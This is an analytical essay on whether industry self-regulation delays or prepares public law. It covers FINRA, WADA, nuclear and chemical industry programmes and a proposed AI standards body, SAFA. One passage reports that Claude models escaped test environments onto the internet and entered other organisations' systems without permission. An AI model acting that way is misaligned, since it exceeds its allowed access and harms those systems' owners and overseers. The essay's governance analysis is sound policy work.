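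Leaving the committee also reduced the United States' influence. In September 2026 the committee voted unanimously to stop host countries' anti-doping agencies from choosing which athletes to test at the Olympics, and the United States is the next summer host. The rule takes effect in January 2027, according to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026), a report for Chinese state media.

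### What backing gives and what it costs

Government backing makes it harder to leave a private body. A broker who leaves FINRA gives up a livelihood, and a country outside the anti-doping system risks its place at the Olympics. Both bodies can therefore impose penalties that would drive members out of a voluntary association. Both also need to allow appeals to someone outside the body, because a member that cannot leave has no other defence against a bad decision.

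FINRA's power depends on the government of one country. Congress could abolish it, the SEC could withhold the approvals it needs, and a Supreme Court decision could take away its power to fine. Its reputation may also carry less weight abroad. Google DeepMind's chief executive has proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry decide international standards.

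Because WADA depends on many governments, it can survive a dispute with the richest of them, but it cannot take on most of them at once. Bańka said in late 2026 that 60 to 70 countries had not yet brought their laws into line with the new version of the code, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sport-Express' *ВАДА не планирует сразу вводить санкции против 60-70 стран* (2026), WADA will offer them help before it considers any penalty.

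## Does private oversight delay public law or prepare the way for it?

FINRA and WADA get much of their power from governments. Other private bodies start in areas where lawmakers have not yet acted, and their existence may affect whether lawmakers ever do.

One hypothesis is that private rules pre-empt public ones because companies adopt modest restraints, the problem looks solved, and lawmakers move on to other issues. *Stark choices for corporate reform* (Kovvali, 2023) cites the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who call corporate pledges to support workers, communities and other stakeholders "counterproductive" because they "deflect outside pressures" for government action.

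The rival hypothesis is that private rules prepare the way for law. They show that a precaution is affordable and give people practice in checking it. They also leave some companies bearing the cost and wanting their competitors to bear it too. The same company could have one motive to delay law and another to support it. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied a voluntary programme for cutting toxic pollution, mention two possible reasons for cutting pollution voluntarily: to discourage campaigns for tighter standards, or to encourage tighter standards that burden rivals.

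### Making a law not worth the fight

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives a precise model of the pre-emption hypothesis. In the model, citizens who want a law must organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. Companies first choose how far to restrain themselves, and citizens then decide whether a campaign for stricter limits is still worth the cost.

In a simplified version, a law would cut pollution by L percentage points, companies have already cut it by v, each point is worth b to the citizens, and a campaign costs K and is certain to succeed. The citizens campaign only if

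b(L − v) > K

so the smallest voluntary cut that prevents a campaign is v = L − K/b.

Suppose a law would require a 60% cut, and a campaign for it would cost people living near the plants $20 million. Each percentage point of the cut is worth $1 million to them and costs the companies $0.5 million. A voluntary cut of 40% is then enough to prevent the campaign, because the remaining 20 points are worth no more to residents than the campaign would cost.

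| $ million | Campaign and law (60% cut) | Voluntary cut (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to nearby residents | 60 | 40 |
| Cost of the campaign | −20 | 0 |
| Cost to the companies | −30 | −20 |
| Total | 10 | 20 |
| Benefit to people further away | 60 | 40 |
| Total including them | 70 | 60 |

If only the residents and the companies matter, society gains from pre-emption, because the residents are $40 million better off either way and the companies save $10 million. This deterrence is unusual. A company usually deters a challenger by making the challenge less rewarding, but here the companies make their opponents better off whether or not those opponents campaign. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which nobody loses, once the cost of influencing policy is counted.

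Society loses from a voluntary cut when the people who might campaign are only some of those at risk. In the last two rows, people further away would also gain $1 million from each point but take no part in politics. The residents don't count those gains when they decide that a campaign isn't worth it, so the voluntary cut becomes the worse outcome by $10 million. Dangerous technologies fit this case well, because an escaped pathogen can reach people who have never heard of the laboratory.

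The model also predicts that companies will do least where citizens find it hardest to organise. If the campaign cost $50 million, a 10% cut would be enough to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals, where companies reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups grew. This is evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it does not show that the reductions prevented one from being passed.

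Companies may also promise the 40% cut and deliver less once the campaign ends. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and 11 companies scored zero on securing their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some may do more than they disclose. But with a similar shortfall, the cut in the example would be about 21%, and the residents would have given up their campaign for about half of what they expected.

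Even honest self-regulation can slow things down. A later paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, models companies, activists and a regulator over time and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

### Do people lose interest in a law?

The model assumes that citizens calculate their responses. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials actually respond. The researchers recruited the activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation group. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured participants' demand for government regulation.

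Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The results for activists and officials are more worrying, because these people follow the subject and might have been expected to keep pressing for stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. By that measure, the nuclear operators' associations, which have universal membership, are better placed to forestall a law than the DNA companies' consortium, which many suppliers have not joined.

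Later experiments mostly agree, though they differ on whether the companies have to be credible. Amengual and Bartley (2022), in *Global Markets, Corporate Assurances, and the Legitimacy of State Intervention*, surveyed 4,489 American adults in early 2020. Each participant read scenarios that randomly combined a product, a labour or environmental problem in its supply chain, and statements from campaigners and companies. Corporate promises of reform made government action seem less important to people of all political views, whether or not the promises were credible. General talk of ethics or charity had no such effect, according to the American Sociological Association's *Exploitation, Corporate Responsibility, or State Regulation?* (2022). Child labour and toxic emissions produced more support for bans than unpaid wages did.

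*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a national referendum on whether to regulate Swiss companies' conduct in other countries. About 60% of the 1,564 participants initially supported state intervention, and only credible initiatives substantially reduced that support. Perhaps Swiss voters were harder to satisfy because people facing a real vote examine a company's promises more closely than people reading about a distant factory in a survey.

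NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a summary from a Swiss research programme, reports that voluntary measures can lower Swiss public support for regulation if companies accept outside audits and keep cooperating across sectors. The American chemical industry added outside audits to Responsible Care, but they had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. Outside audits may therefore weaken support for regulation while doing little for safety.

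Legislators, too, may lose interest in a problem that private groups are already addressing. Druckman and Valdes tested how American state legislators responded to messages from constituents. When a message mentioned private politics, in which activists and companies deal with a problem without the legislature, legislators of both parties engaged less with the constituent, and Republicans became less likely to take policy action. Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators get less credit for a change that others are already making.

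In two studies, however, announcements that companies had adopted practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs sometimes increased support for a law, depending on people's politics. One possible reason is that people took the announcements as a sign of a problem that needed a rule.

Private oversight has more room to pre-empt public law when people are less insistent on government control. For AI, survey results on this depend on how the question is asked. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, published by a group that campaigns on the issue, found that American voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals that differed in several ways at once. Putting the government in charge instead of technology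 firms made a proposal only about three percentage points more likely to win, whereas putting safety ahead of innovation made it 12 points more likely. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Many people seem to care more about safety than about who provides it, which would make a convincing private scheme an attractive substitute for law.

### The nuclear training rule

Survey opinions alone don't show that private oversight has kept a law from being passed. There is clearer evidence from American nuclear power, where a private programme delayed a public rule and the regulator said so at the time.

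In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to set requirements for training nuclear plant staff, through regulations or other suitable guidance. The NRC responded in March 1985 with a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation programme. According to a Department of Justice brief, the commission was "deferring rulemaking" for at least two years to give the industry a chance to meet the law's goals without regulations.

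INPO used the time well. By September 1985 it had set up an academy to run the accreditation, and within five months it had accredited 131 training programmes at 31 sites, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its president, Zack Pate, threatened to name companies that missed the deadlines, which was unusual for such a secretive organisation.

The campaign group Public Citizen sued the NRC, and in April 1990 a federal appeals court found that the policy statement did not meet Congress's demand for mandatory requirements. The commission asked for a rehearing but adopted a binding rule in April 1993 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Adopts Requirements for Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*, 1993). The delay, initially set at a minimum of two years, had lasted eight.

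This case partly supports both hypotheses. INPO's programme gave the regulator a reason to wait, and without a lawsuit it might have waited indefinitely. But because of the programme, many plants had accredited training years before the law required it, and the NRC could see that such training was practical. The delay may have done little harm to safety at plants that took accreditation seriously, but it left the regulator with weaker means of dealing with any that did not.

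### What the order of events cannot settle

The wider histories of the three industries are just as ambiguous. In nuclear power, a public regulator already existed when the industry founded INPO in 1979, so private oversight could slow particular rules but could not prevent regulation. In chemicals, the law gradually overtook Responsible Care after 1988, which suggests either that the programme prepared the way for it or that it failed to delay it. In gene synthesis, voluntary federal guidance followed the companies' protocol within a year, but 17 years after the protocol, a law binding every American supplier was still a proposal.

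The order of events can't show whether private oversight delayed public law or prepared the way for it, because nobody knows which laws would have passed without the private programmes. If the consortium had not existed, Congress might have required DNA screening by 2015, or it might have ignored the subject because there were no screening companies to explain how it could work.

If companies regulate themselves because a law is coming, as Maxwell and colleagues suggest, private rules will often appear shortly before public ones without having helped to produce them. A voluntary scheme can also be wrongly blamed for the absence of a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers agreements in which a government offers companies publicity and modest help for reaching environmental goals. Such agreements may be weak tools that governments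 use when political opposition has already ruled out a tax.

Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who hears about a private programme, but they measure opinions shortly afterwards. A better test would compare similar states or countries where private rules arrived at different times for reasons unrelated to politics. Few such comparisons are possible for dangerous technologies, because the private bodies that oversee them tend to cover a whole country or the whole world. The nuclear training case is more informative than most because the regulator stated its reason for waiting.

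### Rules that small rivals cannot afford

When companies stop resisting a law and start asking for one, critics sometimes suspect them of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The large AI companies, among others, have faced this charge. For example, if screening staff and audits cost every DNA supplier $200,000 a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $100 million and 20% for one with sales of $1 million.

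The companies' behaviour fits the charge. Large American DNA suppliers support compulsory screening, and they already have the staff and software to do it. An established company may also gain if regulators inspect volunteers less often, which Innes and Sam mention as another possible motive. The public might not object, since the Swiss research found citizens willing to reward voluntary environmental action with softer enforcement. A small firm that could not afford the voluntary programme would then have to pay to comply with the law and would be inspected more often than firms that had joined.

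However, an honest company would support the same law to stop losing orders to suppliers that skip screening, so a company's support for regulation does not show its motive. The details it lobbies for are better evidence. A company that wants safety should accept cheaper ways of meeting the same standard, but one that wants protection from competitors has reason to insist on paperwork that only a large legal department can handle.

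Experience also suggests that private standards can impose only limited costs. In The Regulatory Review, Maurer observes that successful standards, notably in fishing and timber, avoid raising the final price to consumers. Smaller producers can sometimes respond to an expensive standard by creating their own, and in timber the competing standards have grown more alike over time. Small firms lose that option when a law makes a private standard compulsory, which probably puts them in greater danger.

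Opponents of any safety law have an incentive to claim that it favours big business, whether or not it does, because the claim can increase opposition. In research on climate policy, people who disliked large corporations were more opposed to climate action if they had encountered the idea that such companies cope more easily with the rules.

Exempting small firms, a common remedy for compliance costs, would work poorly for DNA synthesis because an attacker could order from an exempt supplier. Reducing those costs is safer. Free screening software such as Commec already covers part of them, and a government could pay for small suppliers' audits, which would cost much less than the damage one missed order might cause.

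## Could a body founded by AI companies gain real authority?

Frontier AI companies are the latest to offer to restrain themselves while lawmakers hesitate. In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a testing body that the US government would supervise. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning one without government oversight.

### From a federal watchdog to an industry project

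In June the US government held up the release of several AI models without settled rules for doing so. It froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid similar treatment, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

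On 14 July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, used *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to propose a federally supervised standards body modelled on FINRA. AI companies would provide most of its funding, because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and highly paid specialists. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

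A company would hand over a frontier model up to 30 days before release. Testers would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to find out whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or evaded its safeguards. The companies would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them.

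Companies would take part voluntarily until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would give the body real power, since a company that refused the tests would lose the American market. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger grew. He told Axios that independent experts should make up a majority of its board and that he hoped it would be running by the end of the year.

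The Trump administration was considering something similar. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) describes it as a public-private body that would supervise model releases. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early September the administration was weighing two options, both run by industry. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had reportedly called President Trump about the proposal.

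Accounts of why the order stalled differ slightly, though both could be true. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it lacked support inside the administration. In a Chinese account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved. That was hard because a consensus would presumably have to include Zuckerberg and Huang.

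The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight.

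### What the companies plan

Only part of the plan has official confirmation. The rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information and from other outlets' summaries of its report.

| Subject | The plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body |
| Name | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Reported as tentative |
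| Government role | None at first | Reported; some company representatives hope for one later |
| Launch | End of 2026 or early 2027 | Reported; no confirmed launch |
| Main tasks | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Reported |
| Its own tests of models | Possible | Reported as under debate |
| Members | Not decided | Reported |
| Penalties | Not disclosed | Unknown |

SAFA would mostly write rules and approve the people who check compliance. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, and decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs. It would also write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and define what the companies' earlier voluntary promises should mean. Those definitions would be useful because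 nobody can check a promise to test a model "responsibly" until someone defines a responsible test.

The founders disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some people in the planning group think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. A testing team would make SAFA more expensive but less dependent on auditors whom the companies pay and who might lose a client by being strict.

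The people under consideration come from both American political parties. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, were reportedly candidates for chief executive. The shortlist for chair included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who runs the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. 李 adds that the planners had not yet approached some of these people and may have dropped others.

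Christiano's case shows how few experts are free of ties to the companies. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, so as an adviser to SAFA he would help set rules for a company he helps govern. SAFA could require advisers to give up such posts, but it would then have fewer people to choose from.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded one industry group for AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum. Someone who had worked with it doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and officials sometimes set up new institutions to respond to public concern.

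### The White House accord

Five days after the report about SAFA, six executives and Trump signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord after pitching the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*).

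The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The companies also agree to meet and set standards together, which overlaps with SAFA's planned work.

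The accord gives no official the power to penalise a company that breaks these promises. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as not legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". American consumer law may allow some indirect enforcement. It forbids companies to deceive their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against a company that falsely advertised its compliance. The case would punish only the false claim, and a company could avoid the risk by not advertising its compliance.

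The accord does cover companies that SAFA may lack. Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed, although Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed new regulation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House event but did not sign. The accord probably drew wider support because it demands little. The accord fits the hypothesis that companies adopt modest restraints to make a law look less urgent, but the signatories also accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes.

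The promises had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. (SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now appears on the list in place of xAI.) According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

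These dates make the accord easier to check, but they mostly concern setting up a system. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

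The timing is also awkward. SAFA is supposed to decide who is qualified to audit AI companies, but the companies must hire auditors before the end of the year, and SAFA may not exist until 2027. Each company will therefore choose its first auditor without a shared standard. If SAFA later sets a demanding standard, some of those auditors may fail to meet it, and their clients will have a reason to argue for an easier one.

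### How SAFA fares on the five questions

SAFA's founders have not published a charter, so any judgement of its legitimacy is provisional.

SAFA's founders have consented to it, and other companies would presumably join by choice, but no government has endorsed it. The White House told the companies to organise themselves first, which amounts to standing aside. SAFA would therefore start with Buchanan and Keohane's presumption against it. On 22 September, two days before the report about SAFA, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, so those governments evidently want something else.

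The people affected include anyone whom a cyberattack or an engineered disease could reach, but reports of the plan do not mention a seat for them. Hassabis's July proposal was somewhat better in this respect because it included an independent majority and a place for developers of open-source models, but it is unclear whether SAFA will keep either. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, also gives the public no vote, but a federal regulator can step in if INPO is too lenient, whereas SAFA would have no such regulator.

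Funding could be a serious weakness. If the three founders paid equal shares of the budget and one left after an unwelcome finding, SAFA would lose a third of its income. The anti-doping agency, WADA, had to make cuts after losing a much smaller share. SAFA could protect itself by collecting several years' dues in advance, which would also work like the deposit in the earlier model of expulsion.

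No report describes an appeal system. A small developer might want to challenge an unfair test, and a hospital or a foreign government might want to challenge a decision to pass a dangerous model. SAFA also has to decide what to publish. It could say which models it tested, which ones passed and how long the testers had, without revealing the details of a dangerous test.

### What would a member lose by leaving?

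Rearranging the earlier model of expulsion shows how much membership would have to be worth. With M as its yearly value, c the yearly cost of a rule, p the chance of detection and r the discount rate, a company complies if

M ≥ c(1 + r/p)

The table applies this to invented numbers, with every rule costing a company $1 billion a year, mostly in delayed sales.

| Rule | Chance of detection, p | Discount rate, r | Membership must be worth at least |
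|---|---|---|---|
| Submit models for testing before public release | 1 | 0.1 | $1.1 billion a year |
| Control models used only inside the company | 0.1 | 0.1 | $2 billion a year |
| Submit models, in a company that thinks the next few years are decisive | 1 | 1 | $2 billion a year |
| Control internal models, in the same company | 0.1 | 1 | $11 billion a year |

Skipping a pre-release test is easy to detect, since a company cannot secretly launch a product to the public. SAFA would find it much harder to know what happens inside a company before release, and several of the year's known incidents happened during testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. A test shortly before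 release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents, and outsiders know about them mainly because the companies reported them.

The discount rate may also be unusually high in this industry. At a discount rate of 1, for example, income a year from now is worth half as much as income today. Hassabis thinks AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human is probably a few years away. An executive who believes this may care a great deal about releasing a model this year and very little about SAFA's good opinion in 2032.

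But the same belief could push companies towards restraint, because their executives and staff would also suffer in a catastrophe. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei when he called for slower AI development on 12 September. As in nuclear power, a disaster at one company could bring harsh regulation on all of them. The model leaves out this shared interest, so it probably exaggerates how much SAFA would have to offer, though it does not exaggerate the temptation to let someone else slow down.

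Hassabis expects prestige to provide much of the value, since only companies with the most advanced models would need testing. Prestige alone seems unlikely to be worth billions of dollars to a company that is already famous. Large customers could add to the value of joining by refusing to buy from developers outside SAFA, and insurers could charge those developers more. The most effective customer might be the federal government, which could write SAFA's standards into its AI contracts without passing a law, much as it has done for DNA bought with its grants.

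### Who could stop a release?

Nothing in the reports suggests that SAFA could order a member to hold a model back. Its founders could give it that power by contract, but an agreement among competitors about when to release their products would raise the antitrust problems described earlier. Under the accord, a company's board committee might block a release, but the committee's members are directors of the company that wants to sell the model.

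Governments have more power here. The United States used export controls against Anthropic in June, and the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model in Europe. SAFA could strengthen such decisions by referring its evidence to officials. But American officials have no licensing law for AI like the one for nuclear plants, so a referral might lead to another improvised order or no action.

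Developers outside SAFA also pose a problem. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to face SAFA's first round of evaluations. 李 reports that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for models that a company runs on its own computers and can switch off.

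Chinese developers have even less reason to take part. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, access to the American market is the only motive Hassabis offers them. SAFA, an association without legal backing, could neither grant nor refuse that access. A Chinese company that gives its model weights away might not care much about losing American customers. In August, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, over objections from Nvidia and others. A ban could keep the models out of American businesses, but it would do little to stop criminals from downloading them.

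This limits what SAFA could achieve even if every member obeyed it. If its members held back a dangerous capability for a year and an outsider published a similar model after six months, the rule would have delayed the capability's release by six months. That might still be long enough to repair vulnerable software, but the members would have held back for twice as long.

### The cartel charge

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs safeguards, but complained about who would write the rules, who could take part and whose interests the rules would protect.

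Altman defended cooperation two days later. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports his view that coordinating and making sure there was enough time to develop AI safely was "great for our industry". He added that people become very frightened at any hint that some companies might not do the right thing. His argument explains why companies might need to cooperate, but it doesn't address Gomez's question about who controls the rules.

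Hassabis's July proposal offers a better answer, because it would exempt any model below the frontier threshold. If SAFA adopts that exemption, a company like Cohere might face no costs. But a smaller developer that caught up would lose the exemption and have to submit its new model, perhaps a month before launch, to an organisation founded by its three strongest competitors. It would reasonably want to know who could see the model and whether the testers had ever worked for Google.

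There is a deeper conflict between enforcement and fairness. As membership becomes more valuable, SAFA's threat of expulsion gets stronger, but SAFA could also do more harm to a rival by refusing or delaying the rival's application. Gomez runs a competing business and has his own reasons to oppose costly rules, but his concern would apply to any successful version of SAFA.

The founders could use SAFA's charter to answer much of the charge. They could admit any company that meets published criteria, set fees in proportion to revenue, let independent people decide on individual models, and send disputes to an outside tribunal. None of these measures would weaken a justified safety rule, so the founders' willingness to accept them would be good evidence of their motives.

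### The rival proposals

Other proposals would give the job to governments. Axios reports that Amodei wants a federal agency resembling the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to go through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them.

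Internationally, besides the appeal by 21 countries and the EU, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding safety rules. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggests certifying whole jurisdictions and restricting trade with those that fail. The table compares these ideas with SAFA. Its row on a treaty agency shows what such an agency would probably look like if states copied the nuclear model.

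| Proposal | Who consents | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | Companies that join | Outside testers and auditors, perhaps its own tests | None disclosed |
| Amodei's federal agency | American voters, through Congress | Government review of models | Blocking a model |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | American voters, through Congress | Energy Department tests | At least $1 million a day |
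| Treaty agency on the nuclear model | Member states | Inspections of declared sites | Referral to states or the Security Council |
| China's proposed organisation | Member states | None in the 2025 proposal | None in the 2025 proposal |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Participating states | Audits of national regulators | Loss of trade and of access to AI chips |

### A federal agency

The federal agency would have the clearest authority over American companies. Congress would create it, courts could review its decisions, and a company could not escape by resigning. It would not need to make membership attractive, since it could keep an unapproved model off the market.

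Aviation also shows how such an agency can go wrong. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, partly because Boeing had more experts. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would face a similar shortage of specialists and might delegate its tests to the companies or to a body like SAFA. The FAA could at least ground the planes after the crashes, whereas SAFA could not take a model out of use.

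The minimum fine in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill might also be too small to stop a large company from releasing a model early, since a company with sales of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day. The bill would be much stronger if courts also ordered the company to withdraw the model. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

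Trump is another obstacle, because he might veto a bill or appoint people who would not use their powers. He has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A federal agency would also consult nobody abroad, although people in other countries would bear some of the risk.

### An international agency

A treaty agency could answer that objection by giving other governments a vote. Training a frontier model currently takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find more easily than a small biological laboratory. But a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy. The agency might also confirm that a declared data centre was following the rules and still miss a secret one, much as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq.

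Penalties would be no easier to impose than in the nuclear case. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have a veto in the Security Council. If the agency accused a company in either country, that country's government could protect the company. The agency could still be worth having, because each government might be more willing to restrain its own companies if inspectors could confirm that the other was doing the same.

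China's proposal has a better claim to broad participation than a purely American body. ITPro reports that in 2026 China renewed its call for an organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States. Many poorer countries have no frontier developers and little hope of a seat at SAFA, so they have good reason to prefer China's proposal. But the 2025 version emphasised cooperation and wider access to AI, and included no inspectors or penalties. As it stood, it resembled the Biological Weapons Convention's small support unit more than the IAEA. The organisation would also depend on a host government that supports some of the companies most in need of oversight, and China can make the same objection to an American body.

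### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a way to impose penalties without relying on the Security Council. States would set up an international organisation to agree minimum standards for civilian AI. It would certify jurisdictions that had suitable laws and enforced them, leaving national regulators to inspect companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The organisation could require countries to apply both restrictions to get and keep their own certification.

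The plan is based on existing practice. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from a country with poor oversight. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' controls on money laundering and lists countries whose controls fall short, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them.

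In the model of expulsion, trade restrictions would make M very large, because a country that left would lose customers and chips for its whole AI industry. Each participating state could impose the restrictions under its own trade law, so no single government could veto them. Unlike a voluntary association, the states could also penalise countries that never joined.

That reach makes it harder to argue that countries consent freely to the plan. A small country might accept standards it had no part in writing because exclusion would ruin its exporters. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would have a stronger claim to legitimacy if such countries could vote on the standards and received help in meeting them.

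Verification would be indirect. Auditors could read a country's laws, interview its regulators and check a sample of their cases, but a government hiding a project would not show it to them. Import bans would also be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes, so the ban would depend on companies' records of their suppliers.

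The rule would be hardest to enforce against a large economy that stayed outside. If the United States or China refused certification, other countries would have to give up a good deal of trade to enforce the rule, and many would look for exceptions. The plan would work best if both countries joined at the start. It could put heavy pressure on a medium-sized country that wanted to attract developers by offering weak rules.

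SAFA could still have a place in this arrangement, because a jurisdiction could meet the standards by making a private body's tests compulsory and supervising that body, much as American law does with FINRA. The United States could then offer SAFA's tests as part of its case for certification. Under the current plan, though, an auditor would find no disclosed penalties and no law requiring any developer to join.
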